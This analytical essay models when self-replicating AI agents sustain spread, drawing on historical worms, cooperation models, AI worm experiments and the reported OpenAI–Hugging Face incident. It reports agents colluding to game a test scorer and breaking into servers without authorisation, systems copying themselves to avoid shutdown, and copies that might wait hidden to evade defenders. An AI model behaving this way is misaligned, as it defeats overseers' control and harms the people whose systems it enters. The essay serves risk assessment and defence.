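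Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002), in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, explained the fall by adding two effects. People clean infected machines and patch healthy ones, and the worm's own traffic clogs routers, which lowers the infection rate. On this account, the worm had reached roughly 60% of the susceptible servers online by 19:00, not almost all of them, as an earlier analysis had concluded. With their chosen values, R starts at 16 and falls below one as healthy targets disappear and the infection rate drops.

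Defenders in the worm model learn differently from those in the feedback model. The removal rate of infected machines stays constant, but people patch healthy machines at a rate that depends on how many machines the worm has ever infected. In the feedback model, defenders react to the current population and do less as it shrinks, so it settles at a plateau. People rarely remove a patch once they have installed it, so in the worm model R keeps falling after the peak and the population dies out. The contest is drawn out only if the copies can find a new way in, or if defenders rely on removing copies without closing the openings those copies used.

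The fit to Code Red is a weak test of the contest view. Zou and colleagues chose their parameter values afterwards to match the observed curve, and they concede that predicting a future worm would require a way to determine such values beforehand. Router congestion also caused part of the slowdown. The worm's second appearance is better evidence. Its author had programmed it to restart on 1 August, and it then did much less damage because owners had patched many machines since the first outbreak. By that day, people had downloaded Microsoft's patch more than a million times.

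Mirai spread in 2016 through cameras, video recorders and home routers that still had default passwords. Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, followed it for seven months. It infected 64,500 devices in its first 20 hours and then held fairly steady at 200,000 to 300,000. At the end of November, a variant with a new method of infecting devices pushed the total to 600,000. By late February 2017, the total had dropped to about 100,000.

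The steady level in September looks like the plateau in the feedback model, but learning may not have caused it. Restarting a device removed Mirai, but the device could be reinfected if its password was unchanged. A constant rate of restarts and a limited stock of weak devices are enough to produce a steady level, as in the AgentWorm projection. The later declines are better evidence about defenders. Deutsche Telekom patched its routers soon after the November attack, which Antonakakis and colleagues consider the best explanation for the fall from the peak. Between September and February, the number of infected devices fell by 98.5% at Telefónica Colombia, 90% at the Vietnamese operator VNPT and 80% at Claro. These three networks accounted for 30% of the total decline. The researchers suspect that the operators caused it. If so, a few organisations reduced infections in a way that hundreds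 of thousands of device owners had not.

Conficker began infecting Windows computers in 2008. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) describes almost a year of joint work by defenders to contain it. The defenders redirected infected machines' requests for instructions to their own servers, a technique called sinkholing, and the attackers eventually abandoned the network. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that nearly a million machines were still infected six years after the sinkholing.

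Several countries had meanwhile set up national centres to help owners clean their machines. The Register (2015) quotes the researchers as disappointed to see "no evidence for the impact of the leading remediation efforts" on the cleanup. Softpedia reported that the cleanup even seemed slower than the replacement of computers running Windows XP, so owners may have thrown old machines away faster than anybody cleaned them.

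Defenders against Conficker could tolerate infected machines that received no instructions, since those machines did little for an attacker. AI copies would be a greater concern because they can work out what to do next without instructions. Anthropic makes a similar point about AI worms on household devices in The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026), saying there is "no centralized point to shut off". Defenders would then have to remove the copies one by one, unless the copies shared something that a single action could disable.

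### Fast worms, slow copies

Code Red's infections doubled every 37 minutes at first. Its activity began to fall after ten hours, enough time for sixteen doublings. Any human response is slow compared with that. AI copies could spread much more slowly, because each new host has to receive and run a large model. Live Science reports that the Toronto worm spread to about 62% of a 33-machine network in a week. If it started from one machine, the number of infected machines doubled every 1.6 days on average.

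| Replicator | Doubling time | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Blaster, a fast Windows worm | 9 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| Code Red | 37 minutes | 6 hours |
| Palisade's simulator with Claude Opus | 53 minutes | 9 hours |
| Mirai | 75 minutes | 12.5 hours |
| Toronto test worm, if its average rate continued | 1.6 days | 16 days |
| Small models on household devices, if they double every three days | 3 days | 30 days |

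The last row illustrates Zhou and Freeman's estimate of a doubling time of days, which their experiment could not measure. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* points out that the model carrying out the replication was too big for the simulated devices and ran on a separate server. The model it installed on the devices was much smaller.

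The slower rows favour the contest view. Copies that double every three days would grow tenfold in ten days, the median time to detect an intrusion according to Air and colleagues. At Palisade's simulated pace, copies could double more than 270 times in ten days, so they would run out of machines before a typical company noticed them. The large transfers that slow AI copies down may also reveal them, as O'Reilly argued. According to TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says*, Anthropic's researchers expect AI worms to face a trade-off between speed and stealth.

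Defenders can shorten their lag too. In *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi used a branching process to design an automatic defence that stops a worm in its early stages. This defence does not have to learn anything during the outbreak, so it avoids the delay of human learning. The defending agents Clark suggests might be able to learn at machine speed, but he cites no test of how well they would work.

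AI can also help defenders find flaws before anyone exploits them. The security specialists Gary McGraw and Ariel Herbert-Voss spoke to Fortune (2026) about how to prepare for AI worms. McGraw praised the work with Mythos, an advanced Anthropic model, because people had spent millions of dollars on finding and fixing bugs, and he hoped others would follow. Herbert-Voss doubted that money alone would solve the problem, because most organisations already know of more flaws than they can realistically fix and struggle to tell which ones would give an attacker control. If that is so, finding flaws faster mainly adds to the backlog. Faster repair of the flaws that copies actually use would lower R.

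Even quick repairs may achieve less than they did against older worms. In The Standard's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop*, Nicolas Papernot, who led the Toronto team, explains that worms used to exploit a fixed set of flaws, so fixing those flaws protected every updated machine. An AI worm can tailor its attack to each device, and some of the weaknesses it finds are reused passwords or badly configured databases, which have no patch to distribute. One successful repair then lowers b only a little, and defenders would have to learn to fix many separate weaknesses, whereas Code Red required only one fix.

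### Machines that nobody repairs

Many cheap devices have no one defending them, so the contest view is wrong to assume that every copy has an opponent. Bruce Schneier, a security expert quoted in Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*, contrasts these devices with phones and computers, whose makers employ engineers to write patches. He says the way to patch a home router is to throw it away and buy a new one. The Kimwolf botnet infected more than two million devices, mostly off-brand television boxes whose manufacturers do not add security features.

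D is practically infinite on such devices because the removal rate stays the same however many copies there are. That rate may also be very low. If people keep a television box for three years and a copy on it survives restarts, the copy needs to start only one other in that time for R to reach one. Defenders could win every contest on company networks and still leave a large population on television boxes in homes, much as Conficker persisted on old computers. That population would stop growing because it ran out of suitable boxes rather than because defenders caught up.

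Older worms had such refuges too, but AI makes more neglected machines possible hosts. Papernot notes that a human attacker would not have spent time on a corner coffee shop or a rarely used laptop, whereas an AI worm can use both as stepping stones.

Defenders may also learn enough to win after a month, but that helps little if most of the harm happens on the first day. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* estimates that WannaCry, a worm that encrypted data in 2017, caused about $1 billion in damage, even though a kill switch its creators had included by accident halted it after seven hours. NotPetya, another 2017 worm, caused about $10 billion. The feedback model tracks only the number of running copies, so it is better suited to copies that do harm by persisting than to copies that do harm on arrival.

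### Measurements that would decide it

With a record of when each copy started and stopped, investigators could calculate b and d for each week and plot them against population size. If d rises with the population while b stays flat, defenders are responding as the feedback model assumes, and the slope of the line gives D. If d stays flat and b falls, either the copies are running out of hosts or owners are patching their machines. A scan for machines that still have the weakness could distinguish the two. Mirai's steady level remains ambiguous because Antonakakis and colleagues counted the devices active each hour, which does not separate additions from losses.

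Measuring the lag takes more care, because defenders tend to count from the first alarm, while the population has been growing since the first copy. Researchers could release a harmless replicator on a closed network without telling the defenders when, and repeat the test with doubling times of an hour, a day and a week. If the contest view is right, slow populations should settle at a level or fluctuate around one, and only those that double several times within the lag should overrun the network. If even a population that doubles weekly overran it, defenders would be learning too slowly for the view to hold. The network would need a realistic share of machines that no defender is responsible for, because copies are likely to last longest on them.

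## The view that cooperation among agents makes the threshold sharper

In the models so far, each copy works alone to start others, so a thousand copies achieve only what one copy would achieve in a thousand tries. Copies that share discoveries and divide the work might achieve more. If a thousand copies together can break into systems that no single copy could, a large population could grow under conditions in which a small one dies out. R would then depend on how many copies are already running, and a population could cross the threshold without any improvement in the AI model.

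### The Allee effect

Ecologists call this pattern the Allee effect, after Warder Clyde Allee. As Crawley and Tanaka recount, Allee and E. S. Bowen found in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in groups than alone. The effect is weak if growth per head rises with population size but is positive even in the smallest population. It is strong if growth per head is negative below some size and positive above it. Only the strong effect produces a critical population size.

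With an ordinary R, growth per head is the same at every population size. A larger founding group is less likely to die out through early bad luck, but its members reproduce no faster.

### One joint attempt instead of many separate ones

In Crawley and Tanaka's model without cooperation, the number of copies grows only if each copy's success rate q is above μ/κ, the losses per copy divided by the gain per success. This threshold doesn't depend on how many copies are running.

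When copies cooperate, all N of them make one joint attempt per interval. Each is a complete running system, as opposed to one copy spread over several devices. The attempt succeeds with probability p(N), and a success adds κ new copies for every existing one. The population then changes by an average of

N[κp(N) − μ]

per interval. Growth still requires a success rate above μ/κ, but p(N) can rise as the group grows.

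To work out how fast it rises, Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. They assume that each further level of search resolves a fixed fraction of the cases that have failed so far. They also assume that each level multiplies the work by a constant factor, and that useful work is proportional to the number of copies. If every step offers two options, doubling the group pays for one more level; if every step offers ten, that takes a group ten times as large. The chance of failure therefore falls as a power of N:

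p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref)·(N/N_ref)^(−β).

Here p_ref is the success rate measured in a test group of size N_ref. The exponent β, which they call the collaboration gain, expresses how much additional members help. Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ gives the critical population size,

N_crit = N_ref·[(1 − p_ref)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β).

In their example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds that joint attempts succeed 10% of the time. Growth requires 20%, and β is 0.035, so doubling the group to 32 would raise the success rate only to 12.2%. The critical size is

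16 × (0.90/0.80)^(1/0.035) ≈ 463.

The next table translates the example into reproduction numbers, using R = κp(N)/μ.

| Copies running | Success rate of a joint attempt | R |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | 0.50 |
| 100 | 15.6% | 0.78 |
| 463 | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 22.1% | 1.11 |
| 10,000 | 28.2% | 1.41 |

Crawley and Tanaka's main warning is that the laboratory would see its 16 agents fall well short of growth and might conclude that the model was safe, although 500 copies of the same model would grow on average. They do not claim that 463 is a realistic figure, and they say their model cannot show whether any present population is near its critical size.

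The critical size varies enormously with the inputs, because the exponent 1/β is large when β is small.

| Change to the example | Critical size |
|---|---|
| None | 463 |
| β doubles to 0.07 | 86 |
| β halves to 0.0175 | 13,400 |
| 16 agents succeed 15% of the time instead of 10% | 90 |
| Losses rise by half, so growth requires 30% | 21,000 |
| Losses double, so growth requires 40% | 1.7 million |

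The last two rows show an advantage for defenders. Doubling the removal rate doubles the success rate that separate copies need, but it multiplies the critical size of a cooperating population by more than 3,000. Small improvements in the model reduce that critical size just as sharply.

### Starting size and reversibility

Cooperation makes the threshold sharper in two ways. First, under the same conditions, a population of 400 will on average decline while a population of 500 will on average grow. Second, once a population has passed its critical size, it may not shrink even if the old conditions return.

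Suppose that each interval lasts a day, a tenth of the copies disappear every day and a success adds half as many copies again. These figures give the 20% requirement of the example. A population of 300 then shrinks on average. If defenders let the removal rate fall by half, it grows to about 600 in two weeks. At that size, the population can keep growing even after defenders restore the old removal rate. In the birth-death process, restoring that rate would have put the population back on course for extinction.

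Growth is easier to stop early. At 600 copies, defenders need a removal rate only 4% above the old one. The population takes about six months to reach 10,000, and by then they need a rate 41% above the old one. They could also remove enough copies at once to bring the population below 463, after which the old removal rate would be enough. If the copies acted separately and R were above one, a one-time removal like this would only delay growth.

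In another respect, the threshold is not sharp, because growth per head changes slowly near the critical size. With the same figures, a population of 400 would at first shrink at a rate that halves it in 11 months, and one of 500 would grow at a rate that doubles it in 21 months. An observer could watch both for weeks without being able to tell which was growing.

Luck also makes the critical size less sharp than the equation for average growth suggests. When copies work separately, some succeed while others fail, so the luck evens out in a large population, but a joint attempt succeeds or fails for everyone. With the figures above, a success multiplies the population by 1.4 and a failure by 0.9. A population of 1,000 is more than twice the critical size, but there is a 15% chance that its first eight attempts all fail, which would leave it at 430.

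A single number such as 463 copies is a poor guide to what will happen to any one population. At exactly that size, the average stays level only because a few lucky runs make up for the many that shrink. The typical population stops shrinking at a success rate of about 24%, which takes roughly 1,900 copies in this example. The gap between the two sizes is narrower if each success adds fewer copies and attempts come more often.

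### What the model needs in order to work

The most questionable assumption is that a success adds copies in proportion to the size of the group. Crawley and Tanaka imagine a shared gate that, once open, lets every member start new copies in parallel. Access to a large computing service might work like that, but access to one machine would not, because the number of copies it can hold doesn't depend on how many agents helped break in.

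If every success added the same number of copies regardless of N, cooperation would hardly matter. The success rate doubles between 16 and 463 copies, but the population is 29 times as large, so additions per existing copy would fall by 93%. Even if doubling the group raised the yield of a success by 70% instead of 100%, R would never exceed 0.52 in this example, so no population would grow on average and there would be no critical size. Strong cooperation in the break-in is therefore not enough unless the yield of each success also keeps pace with the size of the group.

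The model's assumption of a constant removal rate is also doubtful. At 1,000 copies the success rate is only 22.1%, so an 11% higher removal rate would cancel growth. A thousand cooperating copies might well attract 11% more attention than sixteen, if only because they have to communicate. If the removal rate rises linearly with population, as in the earlier feedback model, and doubles before there are about 9,000 copies, the population doesn't grow at any size.

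Growth per head also keeps rising towards κ − μ as p(N) approaches one, because the model leaves out any shortage of resources.

Crawley and Tanaka tested the assumption that useful work is proportional to the number of copies. If copies duplicate some of one another's work, so that useful work grows as N^0.72, the critical size rises from 463 to 1,714. If a bottleneck such as a shared coordinator makes useful work level off at around 1,500 copies, the critical size is about 550, but there is no critical size when β is below 0.026. If copies in large groups interfere with one another so much that useful work declines beyond 1,500 copies, only populations between 761 and 2,610 grow. Such a population would stop growing at 2,610 even with unlimited computers.

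### Evidence on the gain from cooperation

Published data on cooperation in cyberattack tasks stop at 16 agents. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in groups of 1, 4 and 16 on two benchmarks, and Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to the results at each of five levels of reasoning effort. On SEC-Bench Pro, where agents have to produce a working exploit for a known software flaw, β was between 0.025 and 0.069. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, β was between 0.113 and 0.328.

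Each curve is fitted to three points, one of which fixes where it starts. Many other curves would fit equally well but diverge at larger sizes, so Crawley and Tanaka treat the fits only as a check that the data do not contradict their formula. OpenAI did not publish the number of trials or the margins of error. Neither benchmark tests whether agents can start more agents.

If we take the SEC-Bench Pro range at face value, the critical size in the example is between 88 and about 1,800. To estimate it within a factor of two, we would need to know β to within about a fifth. Even then, a critical size of 463 is almost five doublings beyond the largest group tested.

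The BrowseComp results also suggest that cooperation can substitute for individual effort, since the gain from cooperation was largest when each agent reasoned least and smallest when each reasoned most. If replication tasks behave the same way, adding agents would help a population of weak copies more than a population of strong ones. The SEC-Bench Pro results show no such pattern. Sixteen agents produced only about 4.5 times as much output as one agent on SEC-Bench Pro and about 7.4 times as much on BrowseComp, so total effort grew more slowly than the number of agents.

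Larger groups have worked on other problems. Crawley and Tanaka cite an experiment in reproducing software, in which the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of agents, up to 1,024. They also cite evidence that coordination overhead can cancel the benefit of adding agents. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, so laboratories already deploy groups hundreds of times larger than any for which they have published cyberattack results.

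Crawley and Tanaka propose to close this gap with "population pacing" and "ecological red teaming". For every new model, developers would gradually enlarge groups of agents in a controlled environment, measure how the success rate, the yield of each success and the removal rate change, and keep deployments below the estimated critical size. The proposal makes sense even if one doubts the formula, because measurements at 64 or 256 agents would show whether cooperation keeps helping. The estimated critical size would be less useful as a safety limit unless the measurements were far more precise than they are now.

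### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

During cybersecurity tests at OpenAI in July 2026, AI agents cooperated on a scale nobody had authorised and broke into parts of the company's research systems and into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The company's technical report calls it the first known case of a collective of automated agents acting offensively without authorisation.

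OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. From 7 July it launched tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. Stuck agents looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages on an internal service they all used.

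OpenAI let researchers from two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that one agent started the main message board late on 8 July, and more than 50 were using it within a few hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrative access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

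According to the investigators, the agents cooperated to achieve several results that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone. Some agents ran experiments that could make them fail their own tasks but would help the others learn about the scorer. A lone agent would have gained nothing from an experiment whose result arrived after its run had ended.

It is much less clear how much the coordination helped. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period investigated, and METR could not tell how much of the coordination advanced the agents' goals and how much distracted from them. Agents duplicated work and sometimes overwrote one another's files. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods, so the group's ability may have depended more on a few members than on its size. The investigators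 also relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and they warn that these AI readers may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the activity was. Without a comparison between groups of different sizes, nobody can estimate β from the incident.

The incident was not self-sustaining replication. Crawley and Tanaka count an existing system that joins a group as an addition, and by that standard the population on the message board grew from one to about 1,200. But OpenAI had launched all these agents and supplied their computing power, and many joined only after it launched further batches on 10 and 11 July. Early on 12 July a large share of them, including all of the attack's most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended their runs. Activity had fallen considerably by the next day. A self-sustaining population would have had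 to replace its losses without OpenAI launching more agents. Although 1,200 is more than 463, this is not evidence that the group could sustain itself, because nobody has measured the success rate, yield or removal rate for such a group.

Crawley and Tanaka's model does not account for discoveries that agents leave behind. In its equations, the success rate depends only on how many copies are running now, so a group that shrinks loses the ability it gained by growing. On 19 July, however, agents running a different internal model found material from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access to the internal service. If discoveries remain available, a small group can use work that a large one has already done. Defenders who cut a population from 1,000 to 300 would then also have to find and delete its shared records, or close the openings described in them, before they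 could count on its decline.

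## Whether planning and adaptation blur the threshold

When one group of agents leaves notes that help the next, R can rise even if neither the model nor the defenders have changed. People call this adaptation, a word that covers three abilities with different effects on R. A copy may adjust its method to the host it is trying to enter. It may learn from earlier attempts, including those of other copies. Or it may have foresight, which here means choosing when and where to replicate based on how the whole population will fare.

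Adjusting to each host raises R without blurring the threshold. If a fixed method works on one host in twenty and a flexible one works on one in five, b is four times as high, and so is R. But each copy still has the same average rates as the copy before it, so the formulas for a constant R still apply. Small models already have some of this ability. Tom's Hardware reports that in Anthropic's tests, Qwen3.5-9B got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware, though that is only one step of replication. Of the open-weight models tested on the whole sequence, only GLM-5.2, with 744 billion parameters, completed it unaided. It reached all eight simulated devices in four of five trials.

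Learning and foresight go further, because they make R depend on what copies have already tried or on what they expect to happen.

### How a dying line can rescue itself

A disease that cannot yet sustain itself in humans may evolve into one that can. *The role of evolution in the emergence of infectious diseases* (Antia, Regoes and colleagues, 2003) models how this happens. Each time the pathogen jumps from animals to a person, it starts a chain of infections that will die out unless the pathogen changes, because its R is below one. Each new infection carries a small chance that the pathogen has changed into a form with R above one. Raising the original pathogen's R towards one lengthens the chains, which makes an epidemic more likely even if that R stays below one.

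The same calculation works for AI copies. Suppose each copy has a 0.1% chance of finding an improvement, and an improved copy has a 50% chance of founding a lasting population, as it would at R = 2 in the birth-death process. Each copy then has a 0.05% chance of founding one. A single founder leads to 1/(1 − R) copies on average, so the chance that one of them founds a lasting population is roughly 0.1% at R = 0.5, 0.5% at R = 0.9 and 5% at R = 0.99.

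The 5% is an average number of lasting lines, however, and it overstates the chance of getting at least one. At R = 0.99, half of all founders disappear without starting another copy, while a few outbreaks run to thousands of copies and may find several improvements each. To get the actual chance, let x be the probability that everything descended from an unimproved copy dies out. Then

x = 0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 1/(1 + R − Rx).

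The first term covers a copy that finds the improvement but dies out anyway. The second covers a copy that doesn't find it and every line it starts also dies out. The chance of lasting survival is 1 − x.

| R before any improvement | Average copies per founder | Chance of lasting survival | Chance if copies cannot improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.5% | 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.8% | 0 |
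| 1.01 | no finite average | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| 1.1 | no finite average | 9.5% | 9.1% |

Learning therefore makes survival possible even when R is below one. The chance of survival is already above zero at R = 0.9 and rises smoothly as R increases. When R is well above one, learning makes little difference to survival.

The half-percent chance applies to every founder, so the criminal in the earlier example, who launches ten copies a day at R = 0.9, would start a lasting line about once every three weeks. A large population in decline is also dangerous. A million copies at R = 0.9 produce another nine million before they die out, and these would found about 4,500 lasting lines. If the defenders had pushed R down to 0.5, there would be about 500. These figures depend on the assumed 0.1%, which nobody has measured for AI copies, but they show why a defender should not be content with an R just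 under one.

*A general framework for modelling the impact of co-infections on pathogen evolution* gives a real example, the oral polio vaccine, which is a live virus designed to have an R below one but can evolve to spread better. Antia and colleagues expected the R of monkeypox to rise, while staying below one, as fewer people have immunity from smallpox vaccination, which also protects against monkeypox. They warned that this rise could markedly increase the virus's chance of adapting to humans.

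### Deliberate search and random mutation

Mutations arise regardless of what a pathogen needs, and far more are harmful than helpful. An AI copy can read an error message and work on the step that failed, so its chance of finding an improvement may be far higher than a pathogen's.

The difference matters most when growth requires several improvements. Antia and colleagues found that the probability of emergence is roughly proportional to the mutation rate raised to the power of the number of changes required. If each change becomes ten times as likely per copy, emergence therefore becomes about ten times as likely when one change is enough, but about a thousand times as likely when three are needed, as long as the probabilities stay small. In their model, emergence is also less likely if a half-adapted pathogen spreads worse than the original, because its line tends to die out before the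 next change arrives. A planner could deliberately accept such a setback, for example by spending a week preparing a better method while starting no copies.

Mutations arise independently in different patients, but copies of one model that search deliberately may all misinterpret an error in the same way. If they do, a hundred copies may explore little more than one would, and the chance of rescue no longer grows in proportion to their number.

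Copies can also pass on what they have learned, which may raise R suddenly instead of blurring the threshold. According to ynet's Hebrew article on Anthropic's October 2026 report, *כמו וירוס* ("Like a Virus"), success rose from 45% to over 80% when later copies received their predecessors' debugging lessons. If everything else stayed the same, that would multiply R by about 1.8, lifting a population's R from 0.6 to 1.07. A single copy with the improvement would have a 6% chance of starting a line that lasts, but if a hundred copies received it at once, the chance that at least one line lasts would be above 99%.

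For this to happen, the copies must be able to communicate, and the lesson must be general. A fix for a common installation error helps on every machine of that type, but a password for one machine helps only there. The lesson must also work for copies that did not discover it, which is likely if they run the same model. If any of these conditions fails, each improvement stays within the line of copies that discovered it, and the calculation for isolated learners applies.

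### How much the Toronto worm learned

The Toronto worm provides the most detailed record so far of AI copies that adapt while spreading. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes 15 seven-day runs of the worm on a network of 33 virtual machines. The network included Linux and Windows computers and simulated household and industrial devices, and each machine had at least one planted weakness. On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained elevated access to 23.1 hosts and installed itself on 20.4. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations.

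The worm identified the weakness in 82% of attempts and gained administrator access in 44%. Once it had access, it installed a new copy 88% of the time, using ready-made installation tools. It also succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts on three hosts whose flaws became public only after the model's training ended, because the researchers gave it access to published descriptions. These results are good evidence that it could adjust to each host.

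The evidence for learning is weaker. Guan and colleagues note that models small enough for one graphics processor tend to repeat failed attempts, so they built software around the model to record what it had found, detect repeated failures and signal when to abandon an approach. The agent changed its own code several times after a failed attempt. But most break-ins failed because the code was faulty, even though the plan was sound, so a better strategy would not have helped with those.

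When one copy failed against a difficult host, others tried again with a fresh line of reasoning. Their eventual success can look like learning even if no copy learned from an earlier attempt. If every attempt has the same 44% chance of gaining administrator access, five independent attempts succeed at least once 94% of the time. These retries raise b by a constant factor and do not move the threshold. The copies did learn across attempts by sharing login details they discovered, but this mostly helps with particular machines.

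The number of infected hosts rose at a roughly steady pace and then slowed. If lessons had greatly improved every copy, the spread should have accelerated, although a shortage of easy hosts could have hidden a moderate gain. A better test would compare the first, second and third attempts on the same host. The success rate would rise from one attempt to the next if the copies were learning, and stay the same if the retries were independent.

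The study cannot give a value for R, because the network had no active defences and nobody removed copies. It provides some evidence about b but almost none about d. In the main runs, the copies used a pool of processors that the researchers supplied, but in a separate test the worm installed its own model on new hosts in 69% of 32 attempts. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls the study stronger evidence for adaptation than for covert operation.

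### Replication on instruction

Planning also helps a copy get through a long task. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested 32 systems at Fudan University, with ten trials each. Eleven replicated at least once, and the best did so in 70% of its trials.

These systems revised their plans as they went. One that ran Qwen2.5-72B began with a vague three-step plan and filled in the details over 32 steps as it explored its surroundings. The researchers had deliberately left some required software off the installation list, so a system had to notice what was missing. But they told each system to replicate and gave it credentials for the target machine. Their software also prompted the model to name gaps in its progress and plan three steps ahead. The results show planning within one replication, which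 raises b, but not planning about a population.

Pan and colleagues describe further tests in which systems avoided shutdown. In one, they instructed the system to avoid termination. In another, the system was working on an unrelated task when it came across signs that humans meant to shut it down, and in some trials it copied itself before they could. The second test is more relevant to foresight, since nobody had told the system to copy itself.

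Agents don't show such flexibility in every test. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a set of hacking exercises, agents often succeeded on the first try but failed to correct errors or change strategy when something went wrong. Such an agent may adjust to each host but still learn very little.

The security researcher Michael Bailey doubts that adaptability is new. According to Bonifacic, he thinks that automating it would be new, but that nobody has yet shown this convincingly. Past worms support his first point. When a new variant revived Mirai's spread, R had changed because human authors had learned. Automation would shorten the time between such changes and let them continue after the authors had left. The Toronto study makes full automation more plausible, but its network was full of planted weaknesses and had no defenders,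 which made the demonstration easier. Papernot also stresses in The Standard that a human launches the agent.

### Waiting for better conditions

Evolution has no foresight. Kao (2006), in *Evolution of pathogens towards low R0 in heterogeneous populations*, describes a model in which pathogens can evolve towards a lower R, even if this drives them extinct. An AI copy with foresight could foresee such an outcome and avoid it. It could also refrain from replicating while R is below one.

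If copies waited to replicate until they expected R to exceed one, the threshold would look sharper to defenders. Ordinary replicators with an R of 0.9 that escaped once a week would cause about fifty small outbreaks a year, averaging ten copies each. These outbreaks would grow as R approached one, which would warn defenders. Copies that waited would produce no failed outbreaks, so the first event anyone noticed might be sustained growth, perhaps from many places at once if several escaped copies had each concluded that R exceeded one.

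This is an argument rather than a finding, and it is open to doubt because a copy has to keep running while it waits. Stored weights do not start themselves. If copies last ten days on average, only about one in 8,000 would survive a 90-day wait. On a neglected television box, where copies last three years on average, 92% would survive. Long waits are therefore realistic only where the removal rate is very low.

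The waiting copy must also estimate b and d without testing them, although failed attempts are the best source of information about both. If it starts too early, it produces the kind of failed outbreak that waiting was supposed to prevent. Every copy also has to wait, because one that tries to replicate in the first month could alert defenders to all the others.

The closest experiment tested a much simpler kind of foresight. Liu and colleagues told models that they were running as a service on a computer cluster and had to keep the service continuously available. They warned the models that an automated process might reduce the number of running instances and told them to respond if it did, without mentioning self-replication. New instances in the same deployment (the group of instances that the cluster manages together) were exposed to the same process, so a model with this foresight would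 set up a separate deployment.

| Model | Trials in which it started another instance | Trials in which it moved to a separate deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 20% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80% | 0% |

Of the 21 model configurations tested, 18 started another instance at least once, but only seven ever moved. The others kept adding copies where the process would remove them, which raises b without lowering d. Extra reasoning did not help Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which moved in 40% of trials with extended thinking and 70% without it.

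These models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so their failures are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. More importantly, the task required an immediate response and gave no advantage to a model that waited. An experiment on strategic waiting would have to let copies choose between replicating now and replicating later under better conditions. It would also have to test whether copies can estimate the removal rate and whether separate copies reach the same decision without communicating.

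### Harm without growth

An AI that plans might also decide never to increase its number of copies. Ten copies that steal a company's correspondence for a year could do more harm than ten thousand that only use spare computing power, and they are less likely to attract attention.

In a birth-death process where R is exactly one and copies last ten days on average, a population of ten has a 76% chance of dying out within a year. If the copies instead keep track of one another and replace each lost copy within a day, the population dies out only if all ten disappear on the same day. The chance of that on any given day is less than one in ten billion if losses are independent, but a single event that removed all ten would still end the population.

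A defender who measured R over the year would find a value of about one and no growth. But the copies could replace their losses only because they were able to start new copies faster than they lost old ones. If they had used that ability without restraint, R would have been above one. The threshold therefore still applies to the copies' ability to replicate, even though the measured R reflects their choice to hold back. The exception is a copy on a machine that nobody checks, because it can persist for years without starting any new copies.

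R above one is therefore a poor test for harm. It is unknown whether current systems would keep their numbers down in this way. The experiments at Toronto and Fudan rewarded replication, and the termination test required continuous service, so none gave copies a reason to limit their numbers.

### What would tell blurring from sharpening

If learning in separate lines blurs the threshold, defenders should find many outbreaks that die out, and the outbreaks should get larger as R approaches one. Within an outbreak, later generations should succeed more often than earlier ones on comparable hosts, and one line should occasionally outgrow the others. If copies share lessons instead, the success rate would rise at about the same time in copies that are not closely related.

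Waiting is harder to recognise, because defenders would also see no failed outbreaks if no copies had escaped or if they had missed the small outbreaks. To detect waiting, they would need to find idle copies on machines from which no copy had tried to spread. Researchers could test for this behaviour on a closed network by starting with a high removal rate and lowering it on a date that only some copies can learn in advance. If only the informed copies hold back until that date, they have the relevant kind of foresight. If both groups replicate from the first day and improve with practice, failed outbreaks would remain a useful warning.

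## Whether different kinds of host give one threshold or many

A waiting copy may last for years on a neglected television box but only for days on a rented server whose bill nobody pays. It also runs far more slowly on the box. A single R averages over such differences. If copies need more ability to sustain themselves in data centres than on household devices, a model might cross several thresholds one after another. But copies on one kind of host can also start copies on another, which can merge the thresholds into one.

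### Four niches

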